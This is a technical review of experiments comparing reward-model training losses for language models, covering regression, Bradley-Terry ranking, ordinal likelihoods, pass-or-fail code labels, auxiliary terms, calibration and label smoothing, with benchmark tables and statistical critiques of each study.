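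The quality of the labels might explain the difference. Preference pairs scored 93.7 when the disputed pairs were removed but 92.7 when they were kept, which is below the score for pairs made from ratings. The number of pairs probably doesn't explain the difference. The two answers had different helpfulness ratings in 73% of tasks, and the combined preference had a clear direction in 78%, so the two sets of pairs should be similar in size.

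Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.878 after this cleaning. The kappa for the helpfulness ratings was 0.791. Part of the rise is automatic, because they kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and measured agreement among those three. Training on the cleaner labels still produced a better model.

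Reversing the stages, so that ranking came first, produced one of the lowest scores in the table, 92.2. The model still learned from both sets of labels, which suggests that the order matters too. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ranking stage leaves the scores on an unsuitable scale for regression. If an answer has a score of −20 after ranking and a rating of 3, its squared error is 529, so regression starts with very large corrections that may damage what the network has learned. Resetting or rescaling the linear head between the stages would test this explanation, but the ablations don't include this.

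The ablations are therefore weak evidence that the extra labels are the main reason for the gain. The key difference, between 93.7 and 92.9, is only slightly larger than the standard error of a single score, and the table gives only one run per version.

Wang and colleagues raised the final score to 94.1 with ExPO, a method that needs no further training. It takes the change in weights from the regression model to the two-stage model and extends it in the same direction. They tried 28 values for the size of the extension and chose 1.52. The 0.4-point gain is as likely to reflect this search as a real improvement.

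Wang and colleagues also trained language models to read both answers together and write which one was better. The version trained only to name the winner scored 90.0, and versions trained to write a justification scored lower. The plain Bradley-Terry model, trained on the same kind of label, scored 91.5, so scoring each answer separately worked slightly better here. They caution that a larger dataset or more structured justifications could change this result.

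### Forty smaller models

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports the same comparison for 40 language models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues trained each model on HelpSteer2 with regression on five attributes, and on HelpSteer2-Preference with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. They tried ten learning rates for each method and model.

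Their model selection was cleaner than the 70B experiment's. They chose both the Bradley-Terry checkpoints and the weights of the five attributes by accuracy on the 352 validation pairs, and used RewardBench only for the final test. The attribute weights give the regression models some access to preference labels, but five numbers can't contain much information.

Regression scored higher for 37 of the 40 models, by 13 points on average over all 40. These are the mean RewardBench scores, calculated from the published results:

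| Model size (parameters) | Models | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 16.9 |
| 6 billion and over | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.3 |

Ahrabian and colleagues' results don't fit their claim that the difference is much smaller for stronger models, which they suggest could explain why the two methods scored about the same at 70 billion parameters. The difference was 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an above-average 15.8 for gemma-2-9b-it, their two examples of strong models. Falcon3-10B-Instruct, the largest model in the set, had the largest difference, 28.2 points. The difference was smallest among the weakest models, where both methods did badly.

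The Bradley-Terry scores are so low that something probably went wrong in training. Larger language models usually make better reward models, as they did with regression, but the Bradley-Terry scores hardly rose with size. On the Chat category, Falcon3-7B-Instruct scored 50.6% with Bradley-Terry, no better than guessing, and 96.6% with regression. The loss itself can't be the reason for the low scores, since an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model in Dorka's comparison scored 83.6 overall after training on other data.

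Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss. The short training may also have contributed. One epoch of pairs is roughly 106 steps, including 20 warm-up steps with a reduced learning rate, while two epochs of rated answers are roughly 600 steps if each answer counts separately. The ranking models therefore had far fewer updates to train a new linear head. They were also trained only on which answer won, without the strength of preference that had helped at 70 billion parameters. Using only 352 pairs to choose a checkpoint adds noise too, because an accuracy near 70% on that many pairs has a standard error of 2.4 points.

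For a developer with about 7,000 pairs and a small model, these results are a good reason to try regression first. They are weak evidence about the losses in general, because the amount of training, the labels and the loss all differed. They also don't explain why five-attribute regression led the plain Bradley-Terry loss by only 0.9 points in the 70B experiment.

### Pass-or-fail labels for code

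Code allows a closer match, because the same test results can supply the labels for both losses. In *MARTI-MARS²*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a reward model to choose between programs written by several language models. The language models wrote eight solutions each to a set of programming problems, and each solution received a label of 1 if it passed all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

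For regression, the developers passed the score r through the logistic function and minimised the squared difference from the label y, (σ(r) − y)². For ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry loss, mostly on pairs of one passing and one failing solution to the same problem. Both models started from the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and learned from the same kind of pass-or-fail verdict. However, problems whose solutions all passed or all failed could not provide pass-fail pairs for ranking.

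The test used solutions to 175 other problems, with equal numbers of passes and failures. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing solution scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one. For accuracy, every solution that scores above the median counts as a predicted pass. The two test sets contain solutions from the language models before and after their own reinforcement learning.

| Reward model | Accuracy, before | AUC, before | Accuracy, after | AUC, after |
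|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork starting model | 65.5 | 71.2 | 66.3 | 73.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 62.1 | 67.4 | 61.8 | 66.7 |
| Squared error | 69.9 | 78.7 | 71.6 | 79.3 |

Squared error raised the starting model's AUC by 6 to 8 points, and the Bradley-Terry loss lowered it. The paper also reports rank correlations, which show the same pattern but add no independent evidence. When half the labels are passes, the correlation equals 0.866 × (2 × AUC − 1), and the published figures follow this formula closely.

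These measures favour squared error, however, because they appear to compare solutions to different problems, which a ranking loss never does. Suppose the passing and failing solutions score 3 and 2 on an easy problem, and −1 and −2 on a hard one. The passing solution scores higher on each problem, so ranking accuracy is 100%. But the hard problem's passing solution scores below the easy problem's failing one, which reduces the AUC to 75%. If solutions scoring above the median of 0.5 are classified as passing, accuracy is only 50%.

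The regression model can also raise its AUC by predicting how hard each problem is. This helps estimate the chance that a program works, but it doesn't help choose between two programs for the same problem, which is what this system used the reward model for. The results do not include ranking accuracy within each problem, so we can't tell how much of the regression model's advantage would remain on that measure. But the Bradley-Terry model also had a lower AUC than the starting model, so the ranking loss either shifted the scores of different problems further apart or made the ranking within problems worse.

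The final system gives only indirect evidence. It normally submitted the last program that passed the public tests. When the squared-error model chose among the programs that passed instead, the share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +2.2 percentage points across five combinations of language models. One problem out of 175 is 0.57 points, so most of these changes amount to a single problem.

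### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predictions match human ratings or preferences on average. Answers that a regression model rates 3 should have an average human rating of about 3. With a Bradley-Terry model, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring answer at the rate predicted by the difference in scores.

Wang and colleagues report that their regression models usually give scores within the range of the training ratings, which run from 0 (unhelpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Their best ranking model started as a regression model on that scale, but its scores run from −33.5 to 2.7. The ranking stage and ExPO together therefore made the range about nine times as wide.

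A model can stay in the right range without being calibrated, for example by giving every answer a 2.5. A regression model that minimises squared error also gives less varied scores than people do, because it moves uncertain predictions towards the average. If it explains half the variance in the ratings, the standard deviation of its predictions is 71% of that of the ratings. A developer who keeps only answers with a predicted rating above 3.5 will therefore keep fewer answers than people would have rated above 3.5.

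The difference in scale affects what each model is useful for. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering training data by a fixed cut-off, which a ranking model's scores don't allow. For reinforcement learning, they recommend Bradley-Terry models initialized from a regression model, because these were the most accurate.

A developer can rescale a ranking model's scores after training by fitting a line between its scores and a sample of human ratings. This corrects a shift or stretch that affects every prompt equally, but not the shifts that differ between prompts, such as those in the programming example, which a ranking loss doesn't control.

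Wide score gaps can also make a ranking model overconfident. A gap of 10 implies odds of about 22,000 to 1 that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring answer, which is implausible when people's raw preferences agree only moderately. Dividing every score by a constant chosen on held-out pairs can reduce this overconfidence without changing which answer ranks first.

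## Experiments that change only the loss

Experiments that compare ranking with regression usually change the labels along with the loss. Comparing losses that all use preference pairs is a stricter test, because the prompts, answers, labels and starting model can stay the same.

### Eight losses on one dataset

Liu and colleagues ran such a test while developing the Skywork reward models. They trained Google's Gemma-2-27B with each of eight losses on about 80,000 preference pairs for two epochs, or roughly 1,280 steps, and report one RewardBench result per loss.

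| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
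| Margin squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The Bradley-Terry loss has the highest average but does not lead in any category. Its advantage over the temperature and focal versions comes entirely from Chat, where it is 1.5 points ahead, a difference of about five answers out of 358. If every task counted equally, the temperature version would be ahead, at about 94.5% against 94.3%.

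The paper gives a single learning rate for this model, 0.000001, and doesn't mention retuning it for each loss. Nor does it give the values of the margin, the focal exponent or the temperature. Liu and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient, so multiplying a loss by a constant would make little difference. But the losses also differ in how quickly their gradients shrink during training. For example, the hinge loss has no effect on a pair once the gap exceeds the margin, so it may need a different learning rate or number of epochs. The table is a fair guide for a developer who wants to swap the loss and change nothing else, but it may understate what the alternatives could achieve.

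The training data may also favour the Bradley-Terry loss slightly. Liu and colleagues kept only the adversarial safety examples that an earlier version of their reward model already ranked correctly. If they trained that version with their standard loss, this filtering tailored the dataset to that loss.

### Contaminated prompts

The maintainers of RewardBench told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the training data might overlap with the benchmark. Most came from Magpie Ultra, a collection of prompts and answers written by a language model. The Bradley-Terry scores in the table match those of the model trained on this original dataset in every category, so the comparison of losses almost certainly used the same data.

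The overlap doesn't obviously favour one loss, since all eight models learned from the same pairs. It also did not clearly inflate the scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the suspect pairs and retrained the Bradley-Terry model, its overall score rose from 93.8 to 94.3, with Reasoning up 2.0 points and Chat Hard down 1.5. They suggest that many of the removed pairs disagreed with RewardBench's preferences.

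In the retraining, a small change in the data shifted the overall score by 0.5 points, at least as much as the Bradley-Terry loss's lead over the temperature, focal and hinge losses. Training the same starting model on an older mixture of about 700,000 pairs gave a score of 88.1, which is 5.7 points lower than with the 80,000 selected pairs. By comparison, the seven losses that depend only on the score gap differ by at most 1.5 points.

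### How large a difference has to be

If a model ranks a share p of n test pairs correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 94% accuracy on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks, the standard error is 0.43 points. The overall score, which weights the categories equally, has a standard error of about 0.5 points for the Bradley-Terry model in the table. If we treat two such scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.7 points.

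Both models answered the same tasks, though, so a paired test can ignore every task on which they are both right or both wrong. If b is the number of tasks that only model A gets right and c the number that only model B gets right, McNemar's test measures the difference in standard errors:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose A gets 15 more tasks right than B, a lead of 0.5 points in plain accuracy. If only A is right on 20 tasks and only B on 5, a paired test gives z = 3.0, which would rarely happen by chance. If the counts are 90 and 75, z is 1.2, and chance could easily produce the same lead. Models that start from the same network and learn from the same pairs probably make many of the same mistakes, so a paired test should detect smaller differences than an unpaired one. But it requires the result for each task, and the paper gives only category scores.

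The published scores are still enough to separate the large differences from the small ones:

- **Pointwise cross-entropy** is clearly worse on Chat. It gets about 75 fewer tasks right than the Bradley-Terry loss, far more than sampling error could explain.
- **Margin squared error** gets about 20 fewer Chat tasks right. This is about three standard errors even without pairing, so the difference is probably real for these two models.
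- **The tempered logarithm** gets about 18 fewer Chat Hard tasks right, or two standard errors without pairing. This is weaker evidence, because with seven alternatives and four categories there are 28 comparisons, and one or two gaps of this size would be expected by chance.
- **Temperature, both focal losses and hinge** are too close to the Bradley-Terry loss to rank.

Even a paired test would compare only two trained networks. Another training run with the same loss would start from a different random linear head and might process the pairs in a different order. To find out whether one loss is generally better, a developer has to train several models with each loss and compare the averages.

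### Why pointwise cross-entropy did badly on Chat

Pointwise cross-entropy scored lowest overall but highest on Safety, possibly because a safety answer is often good or bad on its own, for example when it refuses or follows a dangerous request. Two chat answers may both be acceptable and differ only in thoroughness, yet the pointwise loss treats one as good and the other as bad.

How Liu and colleagues collected the data may have made this worse. About 73% of the pairs came from the Magpie datasets, where ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected answers. Another 10% came from OffsetBias, whose rejected answers look well written but contain specific errors. A pointwise model can lower its loss by learning what chosen and rejected answers look like in each source, but those cues may not help with chat answers from elsewhere.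 The ablation doesn't test this explanation.

### Evidence in favour of pointwise classification

Sun and colleagues tested essentially the same pointwise loss and judged it more favourably. Six language models wrote answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. In place of human annotators, they used an existing reward model, which they call the golden reward model. To evaluate each trained reward model, they had it pick the best of 500 answers and measured how much the golden reward model's score improved.

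Their reward models used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to convert each prompt and answer into a fixed list of numbers. They trained only a small three-layer network on top of it, using the preferences. Training took so little compute that they could run more than 12,000 experiments, with five random seeds per setup. They used the same network settings for both losses. They also tried LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, as a pointwise classifier.

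To imitate human error, the simulated annotator picked the better answer with probability σ(β · Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two answers' golden scores. With β = 1, the annotator is right 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1. Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%.

Classification usually selected better answers than the Bradley-Terry loss, though the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the labels became noisier, classification's performance dropped less. With β = 1, classification did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs.

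The classifier's advantage on noisy labels is surprising because the simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a flaw in that model can't explain it. More likely, the Bradley-Terry network fitted more of the errors in a limited dataset, or the shared settings suited it less well.

#### Why the two experiments disagree

Label noise may explain much of the disagreement. Most of the Skywork labels came from ArmoRM's scores, and the pairs contrast the answer it scored highest with the one it scored lowest. These labels may be wrong by human standards, but they follow one scoring rule and should rarely contradict each other. Sun and colleagues also found that the Bradley-Terry loss did better when labels were this consistent. Their results are a reason to try classification on data with ordinary human disagreement. Pan and colleagues' estimates of the error rate in public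 datasets fall on both sides of the 10% threshold.

The mix of rivals that each answer is compared with may also matter, because it can mislead a pointwise classifier. Sun and colleagues drew both answers at random from the same language model, so all the answers to a prompt faced a similar mix. In the Skywork data, the chosen and rejected answers come from several sources and were selected by several rules.

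Sun and colleagues also kept the hidden states frozen, so their small network could only combine features that the language model already computed. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model can create new features, including ones that indicate the source of an answer. Their experiments can't show whether the classifier would keep its advantage with fine-tuning.

The tests also measured different things. Picking the best of 500 answers depends mostly on the scores at the top, whereas RewardBench checks one fixed pair at a time. A loss that helps the model score excellent answers well could therefore improve best-of-500 results without increasing the number of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly.

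#### Pairs from different prompts

Sun and colleagues also tested their recommendation to compare answers to different prompts. With both losses, training on such pairs produced better reward models than training on pairs that shared a prompt. This benefit can't fully explain the classifier's advantage, though, since the classifier also did better in the main comparison, which seems to have used pairs that shared a prompt.

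Mixing prompts helped more when the original answers were similar. One experiment used the golden reward model to score ten answers to each prompt, then paired the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve selection at all, and mixing prompts helped a great deal. With pairs of the best and worst answers, mixing prompts made little difference. Randomly chosen pairs were closer to the middle pairs, so ordinary preference datasets may contain many pairs that teach the model little.

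People may make more errors than the simulated annotator when comparing responses to different prompts. The simulation assumes that the error rate depends only on the difference in quality between the responses, whatever the prompts. A person asked whether a poem is better than a bug fix may have no consistent standard, and the extra errors could cancel out the benefit of these comparisons.

### Losses for scoring each step

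Process reward models allow a similar comparison because several losses can use the same step labels. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the bidirectional process reward model, compared cross-entropy, squared error and a value-ranking loss by training on about 398,000 labelled mathematics solutions.

The value-ranking loss resembles Plackett-Luce. It compares each correct step's score with the scores of the earlier correct steps and all the wrong steps in the same solution. This trains the model to score later correct steps above earlier ones, since a solution with more correct steps so far is more likely to reach the right answer. The loss adds 4 to the wrong steps' scores before the comparison to create a margin between correct and wrong steps.

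They used each loss with a conventional left-to-right model and with their bidirectional model, which also reads the steps in reverse order and combines the two scores. The selection columns below give the percentage of problems where the model picked a correct solution, averaged over 18 combinations of base model, solution writer and test set. The error-finding columns give the mean F1 over the four parts of ProcessBench for one base model.

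| Loss | Selection, left to right | Selection, both directions | Error finding, left to right | Error finding, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 41.7 | 46.7 | 28.7 | 36.4 |
| Squared error | 44.3 | 47.7 | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Value ranking | 44.5 | 47.5 | 23.8 | 30.9 |

Squared error and value ranking selected solutions about equally well, and both did better than cross-entropy. The 18 combinations aren't independent experiments, because they share three base models and two sets of problems. But squared error averaged 2.3 to 3.1 points better than cross-entropy on each base model, so the difference doesn't come from one unusual model.

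Whether squared error or value ranking scored higher depended on the base model. With left-to-right reading, value ranking led by 1.6 points on the 1-billion-parameter model, the two were within half a point on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and squared error led by 1.5 points on the 7-billion-parameter model. These models also come from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

Adding the reverse reading improved selection more than changing the loss did. It raised the cross-entropy result by 5.0 points and reduced squared error's lead from 2.6 points to 0.9. A developer who tested the losses only on the conventional model would therefore overestimate how much the loss matters for the bidirectional one.

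Cross-entropy's advantage in finding errors held for the bidirectional model too, and value ranking came second with both kinds of model.

### Learned thresholds against margins and scaling

Graded preferences allow another controlled comparison, because margins, scaling, soft labels and ordinal likelihoods can all use the same grades. Afsharrad and colleagues tested these four approaches on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, starting from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average RewardBench scores. For the ordinal likelihood, it shows the version with symmetric thresholds.

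| Dataset and starting model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

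The ordinal likelihood scores best in three of the six settings, scaling in two, and soft labels in one. The ordinal likelihood leads scaling by about 1.8 points on average, but by only 0.4 points if the first row is excluded.

The results in the table also seem to vary a lot between runs. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, yet soft labels on HelpSteer2 scored 69.4 starting from one and 80.7 starting from the other. The other differences between the two models range from 0.1 to 2.6 points. Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed, so we can't separate the effect of the loss from ordinary variation.

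Their experiment with mislabelled data supports the same conclusion. They shifted grades by one level in 25% to 100% of the training examples and describe the results as essentially unchanged. The RewardBench averages in those runs range from 80.8 to 84.6, a wider spread than the ordinal likelihood's average lead over scaling.

Tuning may have given the ordinal methods a small advantage. Afsharrad and colleagues tuned the strength of the threshold penalty separately for each model and dataset, while their paper describes the margins and multipliers as fixed by hand. However, they selected checkpoints by accuracy on validation pairs rather than on RewardBench.

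Learning the thresholds wasn't enough for good results. Dropping the symmetry requirement lowered the average from 78.5 to 75.1, and the version with a logistic penalty for each threshold averaged 75.3, both below the 76.8 for scaling.

They also tested the models on RM-Bench, which contains easy, normal and hard pairs. The symmetric ordinal likelihood was best in four of the six settings. Margins beat scaling in four settings, whereas scaling beat margins in five on RewardBench. Which of these two older methods did better therefore depended on the benchmark, which weakens the earlier evidence for scaling from Wang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter models.

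#### Smaller errors and predicted grades

Afsharrad and colleagues argue that ordinal training has benefits that ranking accuracy doesn't capture. With Llama on HelpSteer2, the plain Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the ordinal model made 282. When the models ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap between the two scores was 3.8 for Bradley-Terry and 0.5 for the ordinal model. They see the smaller gap as an advantage for reinforcement learning, where a wrong ranking with a large gap can misdirect the policy.

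The error counts are hard to reconcile with the main results. The ordinal model's category scores imply about 500 errors on the full test, so the error analysis may cover only some of the tasks. The score gaps on wrongly ranked pairs also aren't directly comparable between models, because the penalty on thresholds limits the scale of only the ordinal scores. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry scores by 8 would reduce that model's average gap on these pairs to about 0.5 without correcting any errors. A better comparison would divide each of these gaps by the same model's typical gap.

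Ordinal training might still help the model predict the annotator's grade. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds, after training, to the scores of models trained with the older methods. The best of these models predicted the exact grade for 16.1% and came within one level for 48.7%.

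However, two of the three fitted models did worse than random guessing. With seven possible grades, a random guess is right 14.3% of the time, but the scaled model was right 10.9% of the time and the soft-label model 12.9%. The thresholds may have been poorly fitted, so these results don't show that thresholds must be trained together with the reward model.

### Ratings learned from preference pairs

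*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares its ordinal method, which predicts a distribution over nine ratings, with the Bradley-Terry loss on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Switching to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. The output layer may have changed as well, since the ordinal method doesn't use a linear head.

The paper also tests a 7-billion-parameter model on role-playing answers, this time including a margin loss. The test has 500 questions with five to ten answers each. The overall score averages ranking accuracy and three measures of whether the model gives its highest and lowest scores to suitable answers.

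| Loss | Role-play data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Distribution over ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Distribution over ratings, with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The distribution over ratings scores only 0.1 or 0.2 points higher than the margin loss on the 500-question test. Scores near 54% on that many questions have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the test can't distinguish the two methods. With the mixed data, the margin loss had the higher ranking accuracy, 75.3% against 74.4%. The comparison also leaves out scaling.

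Adding labels of good, normal or bad produced the highest scores, but those labels gave the model information that the Bradley-Terry model didn't have. With them, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.1 to 67.3 on a test of verifiably correct answers but fell from 91.3 to 88.9 on RewardBench. The paper suggests that its quality labels for general data, which came mostly from an AI system, were less reliable for tasks without a clear right answer.

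## Auxiliary training terms and their effect on stability and accuracy

Many developers keep the Bradley-Terry loss and add a second loss to it. The total is then

L = main loss + λ · auxiliary term

where λ is the weight of the auxiliary term. The added term may teach the network new labels, such as attribute ratings, or it may only restrict its scores or hidden states. Some terms make training steadier and leave accuracy where it was, while others raise accuracy by several points.

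### The variational reward model

*VRM* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) describes a reward model that estimates which qualities matter for a prompt and then scores the answer. For each prompt, the network predicts a distribution over the weights of attributes such as truthfulness and helpfulness. This is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for positive weights that add up to 1. For each answer, the network also predicts a set of features, each with a normal distribution. Training draws one sample of the weights w and the features z, and a further network turns them into a score r(w, z). The chosen and rejected answers share the same w.

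The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(r(w, z_c) − r(w, z_r)) + KL terms to priors + λ · L_sup

The training objective starts with the Bradley-Terry loss. The prior terms keep the predicted distributions of the weights and of each answer's features close to standard distributions chosen in advance. The supervision term, L_sup, pulls the weights towards a target.

The target comes from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The developers standardise the scores for each attribute, then apply a softmax to the chosen answer's scores, exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Standardised scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 become target weights of 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. L_sup is the KL divergence between the predicted and the target weights.

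With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the base, the full method beat a plain reward model in every RewardBench category. The mean of the four categories rose from 87.6 to 91.6, with the largest gain in Safety (76.7 to 85.4). On a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, accuracy rose from 89.0% to 92.4%. Some caution is warranted about the absolute figures, because both models scored above 93 on Chat Hard, higher than the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model's 91.4.

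The paper also gives an upper bound on the error rate for new pairs as a theoretical reason to expect good accuracy. This bound is the training error plus an allowance that, with many training pairs, is close to √(k/2), where k is the average total of the prior terms per pair. The allowance does not shrink as the dataset grows. If one feature of one answer has a predicted mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, it adds 0.5 to k, which alone makes the allowance 50 percentage points. The bound therefore can't explain the measured gain unless the features hold almost no information about the answer.

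### What the supervision term changed

Liu, Xu and colleagues trained the model with three versions of L_sup: KL divergence, squared error and a ranking loss. Accuracy rose at a similar rate and reached a similar level with all three, on both training and evaluation data.

Varying λ in tenfold steps from 0.0001 to 1 left the training accuracy curves almost identical. Evaluation accuracy was slightly higher with larger λ, mainly late in training. The KL divergence between the predicted and target weights also fell faster and settled sooner, as expected, since a larger λ puts more weight on reducing it.

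Removing the term caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The paper says the term mainly helps interpretability, because it ties each weight to a named attribute. It also reports "some stability" in the reward curves while a policy trains against the finished reward model, but even there removing the term did little harm. Reward models can also use different scales, so a steadier curve may be partly due to smaller scores.

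The paper presents these results as curves and doesn't mention error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. At 92% accuracy, a test on 2,000 pairs has a standard error of 0.6 points, so a slight difference between two curves could easily be due to chance. The results rule out a large effect of the supervision term in this setting, but they can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

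### Why this says little about the main loss

Every run used the Bradley-Terry loss to learn which answer was better, and only the auxiliary term changed, so the three matching curves don't show that the type of loss is unimportant for a reward model. If a model does about as well without the auxiliary term, changing the form of that term is unlikely to change accuracy much. To test the main loss, the developers would have had to replace the Bradley-Terry loss with, say, a squared error on ratings and keep everything else the same.

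The experiment is also a weak test of supervising the weights, because the target is a poor guide to which attributes decided the preference. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France, and both answers are completely honest but only one is correct. The chosen answer gets a high honesty score, so its target gives honesty a large weight, although honesty can't have decided the preference. The difference between the two answers' scores would be more informative, but the formula leaves out the rejected answer. If the chosen answer scores the same on all four attributes, the target is 0.25 for each.

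There are four plausible explanations when an auxiliary term stabilizes training without improving accuracy. The term may fix the level or scale of the scores, which doesn't affect accuracy. It may repeat information already in the preference pairs, or its weight may be too small to matter. Wrong labels may also limit measured accuracy and hide any improvement. Some of the evidence for and against each explanation comes from experiments with other auxiliary terms.

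### Fixing the level and range of scores

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so they can drift during training. Score centring adds a penalty on the sum of the two scores:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r) + λ(r_c + r_r)²

Any two scores are determined by their gap and their sum. In this loss, the Bradley-Terry term depends only on the gap, and the centring penalty depends only on the sum. If the scores are 103 and 101, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.127 and the sum is 204. Changing the scores to 1 and −1 reduces the centring penalty to zero without changing the Bradley-Terry loss or the accuracy.

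In a network the two parts can still interact, because they share weights. For a linear head with fixed hidden states, one training step on the centring penalty changes the gap by

−2ηλ (r_c + r_r)(‖h_c‖² − ‖h_r‖²)

where ‖h_c‖ and ‖h_r‖ are the lengths of the two hidden states. If the lengths are equal, centring has no effect on the gap of that pair. If they differ, it can widen or narrow the gap, but nothing in the penalty favours the better answer.

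*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses this loss for a reward model that assesses mathematical reasoning. The paper argues that centring separates good and bad answers more clearly, and cites a plot of scores after training in which the two groups are well apart. The Bradley-Terry loss also pushes the answers apart, so the plot doesn't show how much of the separation came from centring. Centring could still make scores easier to compare across prompts, because it pulls the midpoint of every training pair's scores towards zero.

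With this common midpoint, the scores for two excellent answers to one prompt and two dreadful answers to another are both centred on zero, so a positive score doesn't mean that an answer is good. The score isn't a probability either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry score needs an extra calibration step before a developer can use it as a confidence level, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe enough to show.

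Score-range penalties also limit how far apart the scores can move. The InternLM2 penalty keeps every score between −5 and 5, so training can converge at a finite gap even for a pair with a unanimous label. With an illustrative λ of 0.01 and the penalty applied to both answers, the scores settle at about 2.85 and −2.85, a gap of 5.7. This convergence doesn't change accuracy on the pair, because any gap above zero already puts the answers in the right order.

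Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, measured the effect of a related term, −log σ(r_c), which pushes chosen answers towards positive scores. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and tested it on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection. They also used three tests with different kinds of prompts and answers: HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), MT-Bench (human preferences) and RewardBench.

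| Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 400,000 pairs | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| With the added term, 400,000 pairs | 71.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, 40,000 pairs | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| With the added term, 40,000 pairs | 69.5 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 63.2 |

Four of the eight results went up and four went down, for an average gain of 0.2 points. This is consistent with the idea that fixing the level of the scores doesn't improve accuracy, but it isn't a pure test, because raising only the chosen score also widens the gap between the chosen and rejected scores.

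Level and scale can't fully explain the result for the variational model, because its supervision term acts on the attribute weights, and changing those can reverse the order of two answers. But the network can offset a change in the weights by changing the attribute values. If two attributes have values of 2 and 4 and equal weights, the weighted score is 3. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give the same score if the values become 4 and 2.67. The supervision term may therefore select one of many combinations of weights and values that rank the answers the same way, which would make the model easier to interpret but no more accurate.

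### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every preference label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing amount ε, the loss is

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

Label smoothing is the soft-label loss with the same target for every pair, which is a reward gap of 2.20 when ε = 0.1. Smoothing doesn't change which answer the votes favor. If a share q of annotators prefers the first answer, the target becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)q, which is above one half exactly when q is.

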